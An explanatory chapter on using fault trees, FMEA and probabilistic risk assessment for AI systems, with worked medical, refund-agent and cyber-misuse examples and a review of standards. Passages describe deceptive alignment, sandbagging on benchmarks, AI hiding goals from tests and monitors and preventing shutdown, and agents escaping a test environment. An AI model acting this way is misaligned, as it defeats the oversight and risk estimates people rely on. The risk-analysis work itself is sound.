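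Small samples limit what such a test can show. If the second model had found all 30 lesions, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such lesions would still be about 10%. The test would then support only an upper bound of about 0.3% on the joint miss rate in the tree, even if multiplying the two models' overall miss rates gave a much lower figure.

The team should therefore report a range for the AND gate. If the failures are independent or positively dependent, the probability that both channels fail lies between the product of their failure probabilities and the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, if the hospital knows only that the AI output omits 3.1% of lesions and that physicians overlook 2% of all lesions, the probability of the top event is between about 0.0006 and about 0.02, a range too wide to be of much use.

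Measuring how often physicians overlook the lesions that the model missed would narrow the estimate. If physicians who can see the model's marks overlook 20 of 200 such lesions, their true miss rate on them is probably between 6% and 15%, which puts the probability of the top event between about 0.0024 and 0.0051. Collecting those 200 lesions would take a set of nearly 7,000, because the model misses only 3%. But the result would show the hospital that accepts one untreated lesion in 1,000 that the system probably exceeds its limit, since even the lower end of the range is more than twice that.

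## Fault trees for misuse, attack and loss of control

The trees so far describe accidents. Researchers have also applied the method to attacks that people carry out using AI, and to loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. An attacker or a capable AI system can react to safeguards, so the probabilities in these trees are much harder to establish than the failure rate of a pump.

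### A fault tree for catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew an early tree of this kind in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people. The tree shows combinations of events and conditions that could lead to such a catastrophe, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but they saw their model as a foundation for calculating the risk and making decisions about it.

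A much smaller, invented tree shows the general form:

```
AI system causes a catastrophe                       (top event)
└── AND
    ├── System is capable of causing one
    ├── System pursues a harmful goal
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Training produces the goal by mistake
    │       └── Somebody gives it the goal deliberately
    └── All safeguards fail
        └── AND
            ├── Tests before release miss the problem
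            ├── Monitoring during use misses it
            └── Nobody shuts the system down in time
```

This tree has two minimal cut sets with five events each. Even without numbers, it is specific enough to dispute. For example, someone might object that many less capable systems could cause a catastrophe together, in which case the tree lacks a branch.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

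The nuclear industry combines fault trees with event trees, which start from one event, such as a broken pipe, and branch forward according to whether each safeguard works. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the two together to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers this assumption a poor fit for language models, which people use in open-ended ways.

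*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the characteristics of the AI system instead of a list of known failures. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors consider the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do and which areas of life it could affect. For each of these, they ask how the system could do harm by being competent and by being incompetent. They then trace paths forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm.

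To estimate how likely a path is, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it | it exists) × P(harm occurs | misuse).

Each probability is conditional on the events before it, so the formula doesn't require the events to be independent. However, nobody has measured these three probabilities. If an assessor estimates them at 20%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.1%. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.004% to 2.7%. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact values. The formula must also change for loss of control, where the system may cause harm without anybody misusing it.

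### From a scenario to an estimate of damage

Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on managing AI risks, published three connected papers in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues supply the theory, arguing that a score on a test of dangerous capabilities measures a source of risk and not the risk itself, which also depends on who uses the system, against whom and with what result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for using such scores to estimate risk, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

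The analysis begins with scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber paper models nine. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations and included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

They then divide each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected damage per year. The numbers in this example are invented:

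| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt this type of attack | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1 million | $5.1 million |

Each factor rises by 50%, but the expected damage is five times as high. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss most of the increase.

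The researchers calculate the probability of success using a structure like a fault tree, with the attacker's success as the top event. The attacker has to complete every step, so the steps go under an AND gate. If there are several ways to complete a step, the researchers use an OR gate when the attacker can try them all and a "CHOICE" gate when trying one rules out the others. For example, if two independent methods work 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 44% chance of success, while one who has to choose has at most a 30% chance.

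The first column of numbers contains the baseline values, which assume that AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers estimate these values from past incidents and statistics, and an expert reviews each model. To test this review, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows he was paying attention, but not that the other nine values were right. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the scenario doesn't exist without AI.

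### Asking experts for probabilities

To estimate the change due to AI, the researchers link each factor to a benchmark. They ask experts what value the factor would have if a given task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could reliably solve. The experts give estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that a new model's test score can later be converted into a risk estimate.

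The procedure for collecting these judgements, expert elicitation, has several safeguards against overconfidence. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss the estimates as a group, and each revises their own. The process is slow because a single scenario with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios.

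For the others, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the scenario that people had also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% too low, the expected damage would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

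The human estimates had flaws too. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected annual damage. With the best AI of October 2025, the risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence that AI increases the risk of cyberattacks in general, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected an increase.

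The two decreases are partly a product of the method. For quantities, the researchers calculate the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers ranges from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, which gives an average of 23.5. If the language model estimates a most likely value of 12 with AI, in a range from 5 to 20, the average is about 12.2. The most likely value has risen by 20%, but the average has nearly halved because the range is narrower. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

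### An FMEA row for deceptive alignment

Touzet and colleagues also show how an FMEA might treat loss of control. Their example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing a different goal. In slightly shortened form, the row reads:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Alignment mechanism, such as training on people's ratings of the model's outputs |
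| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions nobody asked for, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

"Extremely low" describes the chance of noticing the failure, so the detection score would be 10 on the usual scale. A team that misread the entry and wrote 1 would get an RPN one tenth of the correct value.

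The occurrence score is harder to justify, because deceptive alignment is a property of a whole model, there are few advanced models to count, and it is unclear how to count the deceptive ones. Suppose 30 models all pass a test that catches 5% of deceptive models. Even if every model were deceptive, this would happen 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), so the result gives almost no reason to call the failure rare. The harder deception is to detect, the less anybody can know about how often it occurs, so a poor detection score also makes the occurrence score less reliable.

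Experiments in which researchers deliberately produce a deceptive model could show that the failure is possible. That would support "not zero" but not "low", because the researchers decide how many such models to make. An argument about how training works might support "low", but the score would then express confidence in a theory rather than a frequency, and the team should label it that way.

Detection is easier to study. A good test can reveal deception even if, as Touzet and colleagues note in justifying their entry, deception is by definition not obvious. A developer could train some models to hide a goal, mix them with ordinary models and measure what share the testers find, much as clinics plant errors in treatment plans. The measured rate would apply only to the kinds of deception that the developer knew how to produce.

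A team could also divide the row into parts it can observe, such as how often reviewers give a high rating to a convincing but false answer, and how often a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. These rates would show whether the suspected causes of deceptive alignment are becoming more common, though neither is the probability of deceptive alignment itself. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the extreme score justifies significant investment in further analysis and safeguards, but the severity alone would justify that, without a guess at the occurrence.

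### Opponents that adapt

How often attackers use each branch of a fault tree changes with the defences and with what attackers know about them. An attacker may wait until a backup is out of service, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because its backup is unavailable. Suppose an organization has three entrances to its systems, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time at two of them and 20% of the time at the third. An attacker who picks an entrance at random succeeds in 7.3% of attempts, while one who knows which entrance is weak succeeds in 20%. Improving either of the strong entrances doesn't reduce the second attacker's success rate.

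Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who fails a hundred times to get past a system that detects fraudulent messages, and so designs the next attempt differently. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the chance started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, that figure would be 83%. The opponent can also be the AI system, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment again after the repair in July 2026.

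The cyber models allow for some of this by estimating the number of attackers and attempts with and without AI, but they don't link these numbers to the probability of success. Murray and colleagues point out that more people may attempt an attack once it is more likely to work. Leaving out that link tends to make the estimated risk too low.

### One cause behind several safeguards

The invented tree for catastrophe has three safeguards under an AND gate. If each fails 10% of the time independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that 5% of harmful systems can hide their goal from both the tests and the monitoring. For these systems only the shutdown remains, and the overall probability becomes

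0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006,

or six times as high. If the same systems can also prevent a shutdown, it rises to about 0.051.

Engineers handle this problem of shared causes with the beta factor, but here there are no records to estimate it from. The factor may also grow as systems become more capable, so a value measured on today's model could be too low for the next one.

The same weakness can affect the risk estimates. A model may score below its ability on a benchmark because the testers failed to draw out its full performance or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Every risk estimate based on that benchmark would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if their risk models included this possibility, its estimated probability would outweigh every other number in them.

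### Disputed scenarios and unmeasured numbers

Reasonable people choose different scenarios to analyse. The SaferAI method favours attacks that have happened before, because they provide data. Murray and colleagues accept that this neglects new combinations, such as an AI agent that is itself the attacker, but consider these a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Loss of control has little history to guide the choice, so two groups could draw quite different trees without either making an error.

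Detailed calculations can also hide how little anybody knows. An insurer can compare its estimate of annual flood losses with past floods, but an estimate of annual damage from AI has no comparable record to check it against. If most of a fault tree's inputs are opinions, adding branches only adds more opinions. Experts who estimate very narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

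The best reply is that people make decisions about these risks anyway, and a tree makes their reasoning easier to check. Suppose that two experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe within ten years:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| A system is capable of causing one | 50% | 40% |
| It pursues a harmful goal, if capable | 10% | 8% |
| All safeguards fail, if it does | 50% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 2.5% | 0.03% |

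Their totals differ by a factor of almost 80, but they nearly agree on the first two rows. They can therefore discuss the safeguards, where some of the disagreement can be tested, instead of arguing about how fast AI will progress. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing specific numbers despite their uncertainty. Numbers can also be proved wrong in a way that words like "significantly" can't. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and records show no increase, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

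A tree can also show where to work first. When an attacker has to complete every step, halving the probability of any one step halves the probability that the attack succeeds, wherever that step falls in the chain. The priority of a safeguard therefore depends on how far it can reduce a step's probability and how much it costs. Research priorities depend more on how uncertain each estimate is. A step with a probability somewhere between 1% and 50% makes the total uncertain by a factor of 50, while one between 80% and 95% adds little uncertainty.

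Some bounds hold even when events are strongly dependent. A catastrophe that requires a capable system can't be more likely than the existence of such a system. If good tests show that there is at most a 1% chance that a model has the necessary capability, the risk of this catastrophe from that model is at most 1%, whatever the other branches contain. The bound holds only if the capability is necessary and the model performs as well as it can in the tests. Once models clearly have the capability, the bound is no longer useful, and the case for safety has to rest on the safeguards.

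### The state of the debate in September 2026

Jackson and colleagues gathered 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss these problems. Their paper focuses on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Its co-authors include Wisakanto and several people who worked on the SaferAI papers, so the criticism comes largely from supporters of this kind of modelling.

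Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which method suits a given AI risk, whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which they say is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because n inputs form n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs and each pair may require another judgement from experts. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. The participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building while the data remain so poor.

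Most current models are also static, with one typical attack against one assumed defence. Analysts could add how attackers and defenders respond to each other, but this would require even more numbers that nobody has.

Validation is the hardest open problem. Engineers normally check a risk model against what later happens, but these catastrophes haven't occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, an analyst can use a randomized trial to measure how much better novices do at a hacking exercise with AI than without it, then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. A good match would support that estimate but not the tree's choice of branches.

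The participants came closest to agreement on using several models for the same risk. If models with different structures give similar answers, confidence in the answer increases, and if they don't, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, which is enough for setting priorities. Similar answers are weaker evidence if the models rely on the same benchmarks and few experts, which is likely in such a small field.

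Jackson and colleagues also suggest that many current results may be lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. This is true only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, which nobody can yet check. Touzet and colleagues envisage regulators comparing a developer's estimate with a limit set in advance. An estimate above the limit would be a reason to delay a release or add safeguards, but one below it wouldn't show that the release is safe, because the missing scenarios could bring the total risk above the limit.

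## Keeping the analysis current and judging whether it is adequate

An FMEA or fault tree describes one version of a system in one setting. A pump stays much the same between overhauls, but a team may change an AI system every week, and its supplier may change it without notice. Pan and colleagues therefore want the team to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

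### Same diagram, different risk

Suppose an airline's refund agent proposes a wrong payment in 2% of cases, and a second model from another supplier checks the proposals and misses 5% of the wrong ones. Wrong payments then go out in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of cases. The agent's supplier later switches to a better base model, which is the same one the checker uses. The agent now errs in 1% of cases, but the checker misses 40% of those errors because it tends to make the same mistakes. Wrong payments rise to 0.4% of cases, although the fault tree still has the same two events under the same AND gate.

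A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to analyse. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is international guidance on AI in safety functions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. It warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier testing because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour testers examined. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each self-update as a separate version, with independent tests and human approval of important changes. A higher score after such an update may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test.

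### Events that should reopen the analysis

TR 5469 recommends planning for changes during development, with a protocol that lists foreseeable triggers and the action to take for each. For an analysis of an AI system, the list might look like this:

| Event | FMEA rows to reopen | Fault tree branches to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | All output errors, including those the retraining didn't target; pipeline steps that handled new data | Events that use the model's error rate; AND gates that combine the model with a check |
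| The supplier changes the base model | All output errors, declined requests and tool use | The same, plus causes shared with other models |
| Someone edits the prompt or policy | Ignored conditions, wrong formats, exceeded authority, declined requests | Wrong output or action; the prompt as a shared cause |
| A tool or its permissions change | Every action through that tool, with a new severity if it can do more damage | Wrong or unauthorized action |
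| The document store or memory changes | Outdated, missing and contradictory sources | Faulty input; sources that the model and its reviewer both use |
| The system gets new users, sites or equipment | Rows split by operating condition | Events whose probability depends on the mix of inputs |
| Reviewers get more cases or less time | Every row that relies on their review | The human input to each AND gate |
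| More copies run, or agents gain a way to communicate | Loops and handoffs between agents | Failure of at least one copy; shared causes |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The matching row, or a new one | Every tree whose top event it could have caused |

When the team reopens a row, it usually has to rerun the test that produced the row's numbers. The team needs to redraw the fault tree only if it finds a new failure mode or a new connection between parts.

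Some of these events happen without notice, so the team also needs regular measurements. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, but not that users have started to ask different questions. To detect that, the team has to check recent cases. Suppose it checks a random sample of 200 each week and normally finds a 2% failure rate, or about four failures. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the failure rate rises to 6%, each weekly sample has about an 85% chance of triggering an investigation.

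The threshold has to suit the failure. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests investigating any sustained 5% drop in measures such as accuracy and sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model finds). If only 2% of scans contain a tumour, a model that stopped finding tumours altogether would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy, too little to trigger an investigation. Sensitivity is a better measure, but by the time it falls from 97% to 92%, the model misses 8% of tumours instead of 3%. It is safer to use the fault tree to find the miss rate at which the top event would exceed its limit, and to set the threshold there.

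### Reporting, analysis and corrective action

Reliability engineers have long used a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report each failure, analysts look for the cause, someone corrects it, and the team checks whether the correction worked. Pan and colleagues adapt this loop to AI systems. Each report must include the severity, the versions of the model and its documents, the tools and memory settings, and the exposure. For agents, they also recommend tracking how long the team takes to detect and contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions it stops before they have an effect.

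In this scheme, retraining a model, rewriting a policy and narrowing an agent's permissions all count as repairs. The team counts failures over time, written N(t), and compares the rate per unit of exposure before and after the repair. This check matters more for a model than for a pump, because retraining can change the model's answer to any input, while replacing a bearing leaves the rest of the pump as it was. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues in which an image classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover as they retrained it against deliberately distorted images.

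### One incident, from report to repair

Return to the hospital with the tumour model and two scanners (all details are invented). In March, a technician updates the software on one scanner, and the new version smooths the images more. In June, a follow-up scan shows a tumour that was already visible in April. The report reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model left a 9-millimetre tumour unmarked and the physician didn't report it |
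| Severity | 8, because treatment began two months late |
| How it came to light | By chance, at a follow-up scan |
| Versions | Model unchanged; scanner software new since March |
| Exposure | 500 tumours reported from this scanner since March; physicians had to add 45 of them (9%) because the model hadn't marked them |

The hospital has stored the raw data for 400 known tumours, so the team processes them with both versions of the scanner software. The model misses 12 tumours (3%) with the old version and 36 (9%) with the new one, which points to the smoothing as the cause. But the operating conditions stated that the analysis was valid only until a scanner changed. The update should have reopened the analysis in March, and nobody told the team about it. The FMEA therefore needs two new rows:

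| Failure mode | Cause | Error rate | Existing check | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour unmarked, new scanner software | Smoothing makes small tumours fainter | 9% (36 of 400) | Physician overlooks 10%, measured on the old images only | Restore the old smoothing until the team has repaired the model |
| Scanner software changes without a retest | Technicians don't inform the AI team | Not measured | None | Model rejects scans from software that the team hasn't approved |

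A row for the new scanner software alone would prevent this failure but not the next one, after an update to the other scanner.

In the fault tree, the team splits the missed tumours by software version, with half of all tumours on each scanner:

```
Tumour goes untreated                                (top event)
└── OR
    ├── Prescription is wrong                        0.0005
    ├── Missed with old scanner software
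    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Scan uses old software               0.5
    │       ├── Tumour missing from the AI output    0.031
    │       └── Physician doesn't catch it           0.10
    └── Missed with new scanner software
        └── AND
            ├── Scan uses new software               0.5
            ├── Tumour missing from the AI output    0.091
            └── Physician doesn't catch it           0.10
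```

No scan uses both versions, so the analyst can add the probabilities for the two versions to get 0.0061. With wrong prescriptions included, the probability of the top event is about 0.0066, compared with 0.0036 before the update. For a tumour scanned with the new software, that probability is 0.0096.

The developers then retrain the model on smoothed images. SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of an international guidance document on machine learning in medical devices, advises setting acceptance criteria before development begins, because test results could otherwise influence them. The same precaution makes sense for a repair. The hospital decides in advance to accept a miss rate of at most 4% with either version of the scanner software, and tests the retrained model on the 400 known tumours, none of which the developers used for retraining:

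| Scanner software | Original model misses | Retrained model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 of 400 (3%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |
| New | 36 of 400 (9%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |

The average miss rate has fallen from 6% to 5.25%, but the retrained model is worse on the scanner that had no problem. The hospital can use the retrained model for the updated scanner only, if it adds a row to the analysis for scans that reach the wrong model.

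Finally, the team has to find out whether the repair works in practice. With x₁ failures before the repair and x₂ after it, an approximate 95% range for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂)).

Suppose in the first month, physicians add 4 of the 80 tumours reported from the updated scanner. The rate has fallen from 9% to 5%, a ratio of 0.56, but the range is 0.2 to 1.5, so the model may not have improved. After six months, they have added 18 of 500. The ratio is 0.4, with a range of 0.23 to 0.69, which is good evidence of improvement.

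However, this count includes only the tumours that physicians noticed. If they had become less careful, they would also have added fewer tumours, and the repair would look more effective than it was. Before closing the report, the hospital should have other physicians read a random sample of the scans without the model's marks.

### What standards and laws require

Few of the documents that cover this work are binding, and many of the detailed recommendations come from guidance. The position in October 2026 is as follows:

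| Document | Status | FMEA and fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet | Names neither |
| ISO 14971, medical devices | Standard with requirements, 2019 edition | Its general guidance, ISO/TR 24971, describes both as possible techniques |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600, automated vehicles | Voluntary standards, editions of 2022 and 2023 | Neither prescribes a method for the whole training pipeline |
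| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Prescribes no method for the whole training pipeline |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI in safety functions | Guidance, 2024 | Names both |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | In preparation | Not yet settled |

A voluntary standard can become binding in practice if a law, a regulator or a customer's contract demands it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life and to review and update their risk management regularly. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and consider what they learn once the system is in use. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. An FMEA could form part of this work, but a severity scale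 for physical injury doesn't cover the harm done when a hiring system discriminates against applicants.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An amending law has postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

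ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An RPN doesn't measure this, because a failure can be frequent and hard to detect but rarely lead to harm. The standard also covers hazards that arise when a device works as intended, which a list of failures may omit.

In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It adds no requirements, but NSF, a certification organization, concludes in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) that manufacturers should now define retraining triggers, conditions for returning to an earlier version, and a schedule for monitoring drift. NSF also notes that the guidance mentions thresholds for detecting drift without explaining how to set them.

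The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so it covers the tumour model but not a language model that drafts the physician's report. NSF points out that hybrid systems, such as a language model that can only choose between fixed categories, are harder to classify. The manufacturer has to decide whether the guidance covers its device and record the reasons.

In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues reviewed the standards for vehicles. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for insufficiencies in their machine learning specifications and data, and an annex describes the need to analyse the training process. UL 4600 requires acceptable training and test data and a model that is acceptably robust to variation in its inputs. It also requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, according to the National Academies. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply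 good engineering practice to the training pipeline. Schmitt and colleagues complain that these documents leave the choice of technique open, which is one reason they developed the ML FMEA.

TR 5469 is more specific about methods. It suggests using a process FMEA to find sources of bias and limitations in training, and mentions classification FMEA as an additional method. It also lists fault tree analysis as applicable to AI, but the annex containing that entry covers only elements that can comply with existing safety standards. A company therefore can't rely on the entry to show that a fault tree is enough for a large neural network.

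Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would go further. The German standards body DIN describes part 1 in its project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

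Industry advice can make optional methods look mandatory. For example, under the heading "regulatory alignment", Ranjith links each step of his FMEA procedure to clauses of ISO 14971 and the medical software standard IEC 62304. The links show where an FMEA could supply evidence, but they don't show that the clauses require one.

### Questions for a reviewer

A table can cite every relevant standard and still be a poor analysis. These questions help a reviewer to find out:

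| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Can two people apply the failure definition and reach the same result? | "Unsafe response", with no limit or examples |
| Where does each rate come from, and what is it a rate per? | Someone has turned an accuracy score into an occurrence score |
| Who carries out each check, and what share of this failure does it catch? | "Human review" has the same detection score in every row |
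| What evidence supports the multiplication at each AND gate? | Nobody has tested both parts on the same inputs |
| Which rows did the team add or change after incidents? | The incident log keeps growing, but the table is as old as the product |
| Where does the analysis allow for failures that nobody has listed? | The listed causes account for the whole probability of the top event |

To test the failure definition, the reviewer can ask two people to label the same outputs separately. Their percentage agreement can be misleading if failures are rare. If each person labels a random 10% of the outputs as failures, they will still agree on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The reviewer should instead take the outputs that at least one person labeled a failure and calculate the percentage that both did.

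Ranjith's article, for example, derives a failure rate of about 6% from an accuracy of 94% without stating the exposure. If the accuracy is per image, and each patient has 20 images with independent errors, the model makes at least one error for 71% of patients. The reviewer also needs to know which inputs the testers used and how many of the errors were dangerous.

For a check listed in the analysis, the reviewer should ask for a recent case in which the check caught the failure and for the results of a test with planted errors. If nobody can produce either, the entry may be left over from a template such as Torc's.

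At an AND gate, the most useful figure is how often the second part failed on cases the first part got wrong. TR 5469 suggests that developers can use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. But a simulator contains only the conditions its designers thought to include, so the reviewer should also ask for cases from actual use.

The reviewer can check whether incidents change the analysis by picking three from the incident log and looking for the matching rows in the FMEA and branches in the fault tree. For the missed tumour, the FMEA should have a row for the scanner update, and the fault tree should have a new miss rate.

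The same log can provide a first estimate of the allowance for unlisted failures. Suppose that 6 of the last 40 incidents matched no row when they happened. If that share holds for failures that leave a tumour untreated, the listed causes account for only 85% of them. The tree then needs a branch of about 0.0012 for unlisted causes, in addition to its current 0.0066. This estimate is probably too low, because people are less likely to report a failure they don't recognize as one.

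The FMEA should also have a permanent row for unfamiliar situations, with a named person who decides what to do about them. The National Academies recommend a continuing process in which the system detects unfamiliar inputs and developers collect data on them and retrain the model. But they note that a test of such a detector is valid only if the unfamiliar inputs in the test resemble those that come later, which nobody can check before the system is in use. A team should therefore add controls that work whatever the cause of failure, such as a daily limit on the refunds an agent can issue.
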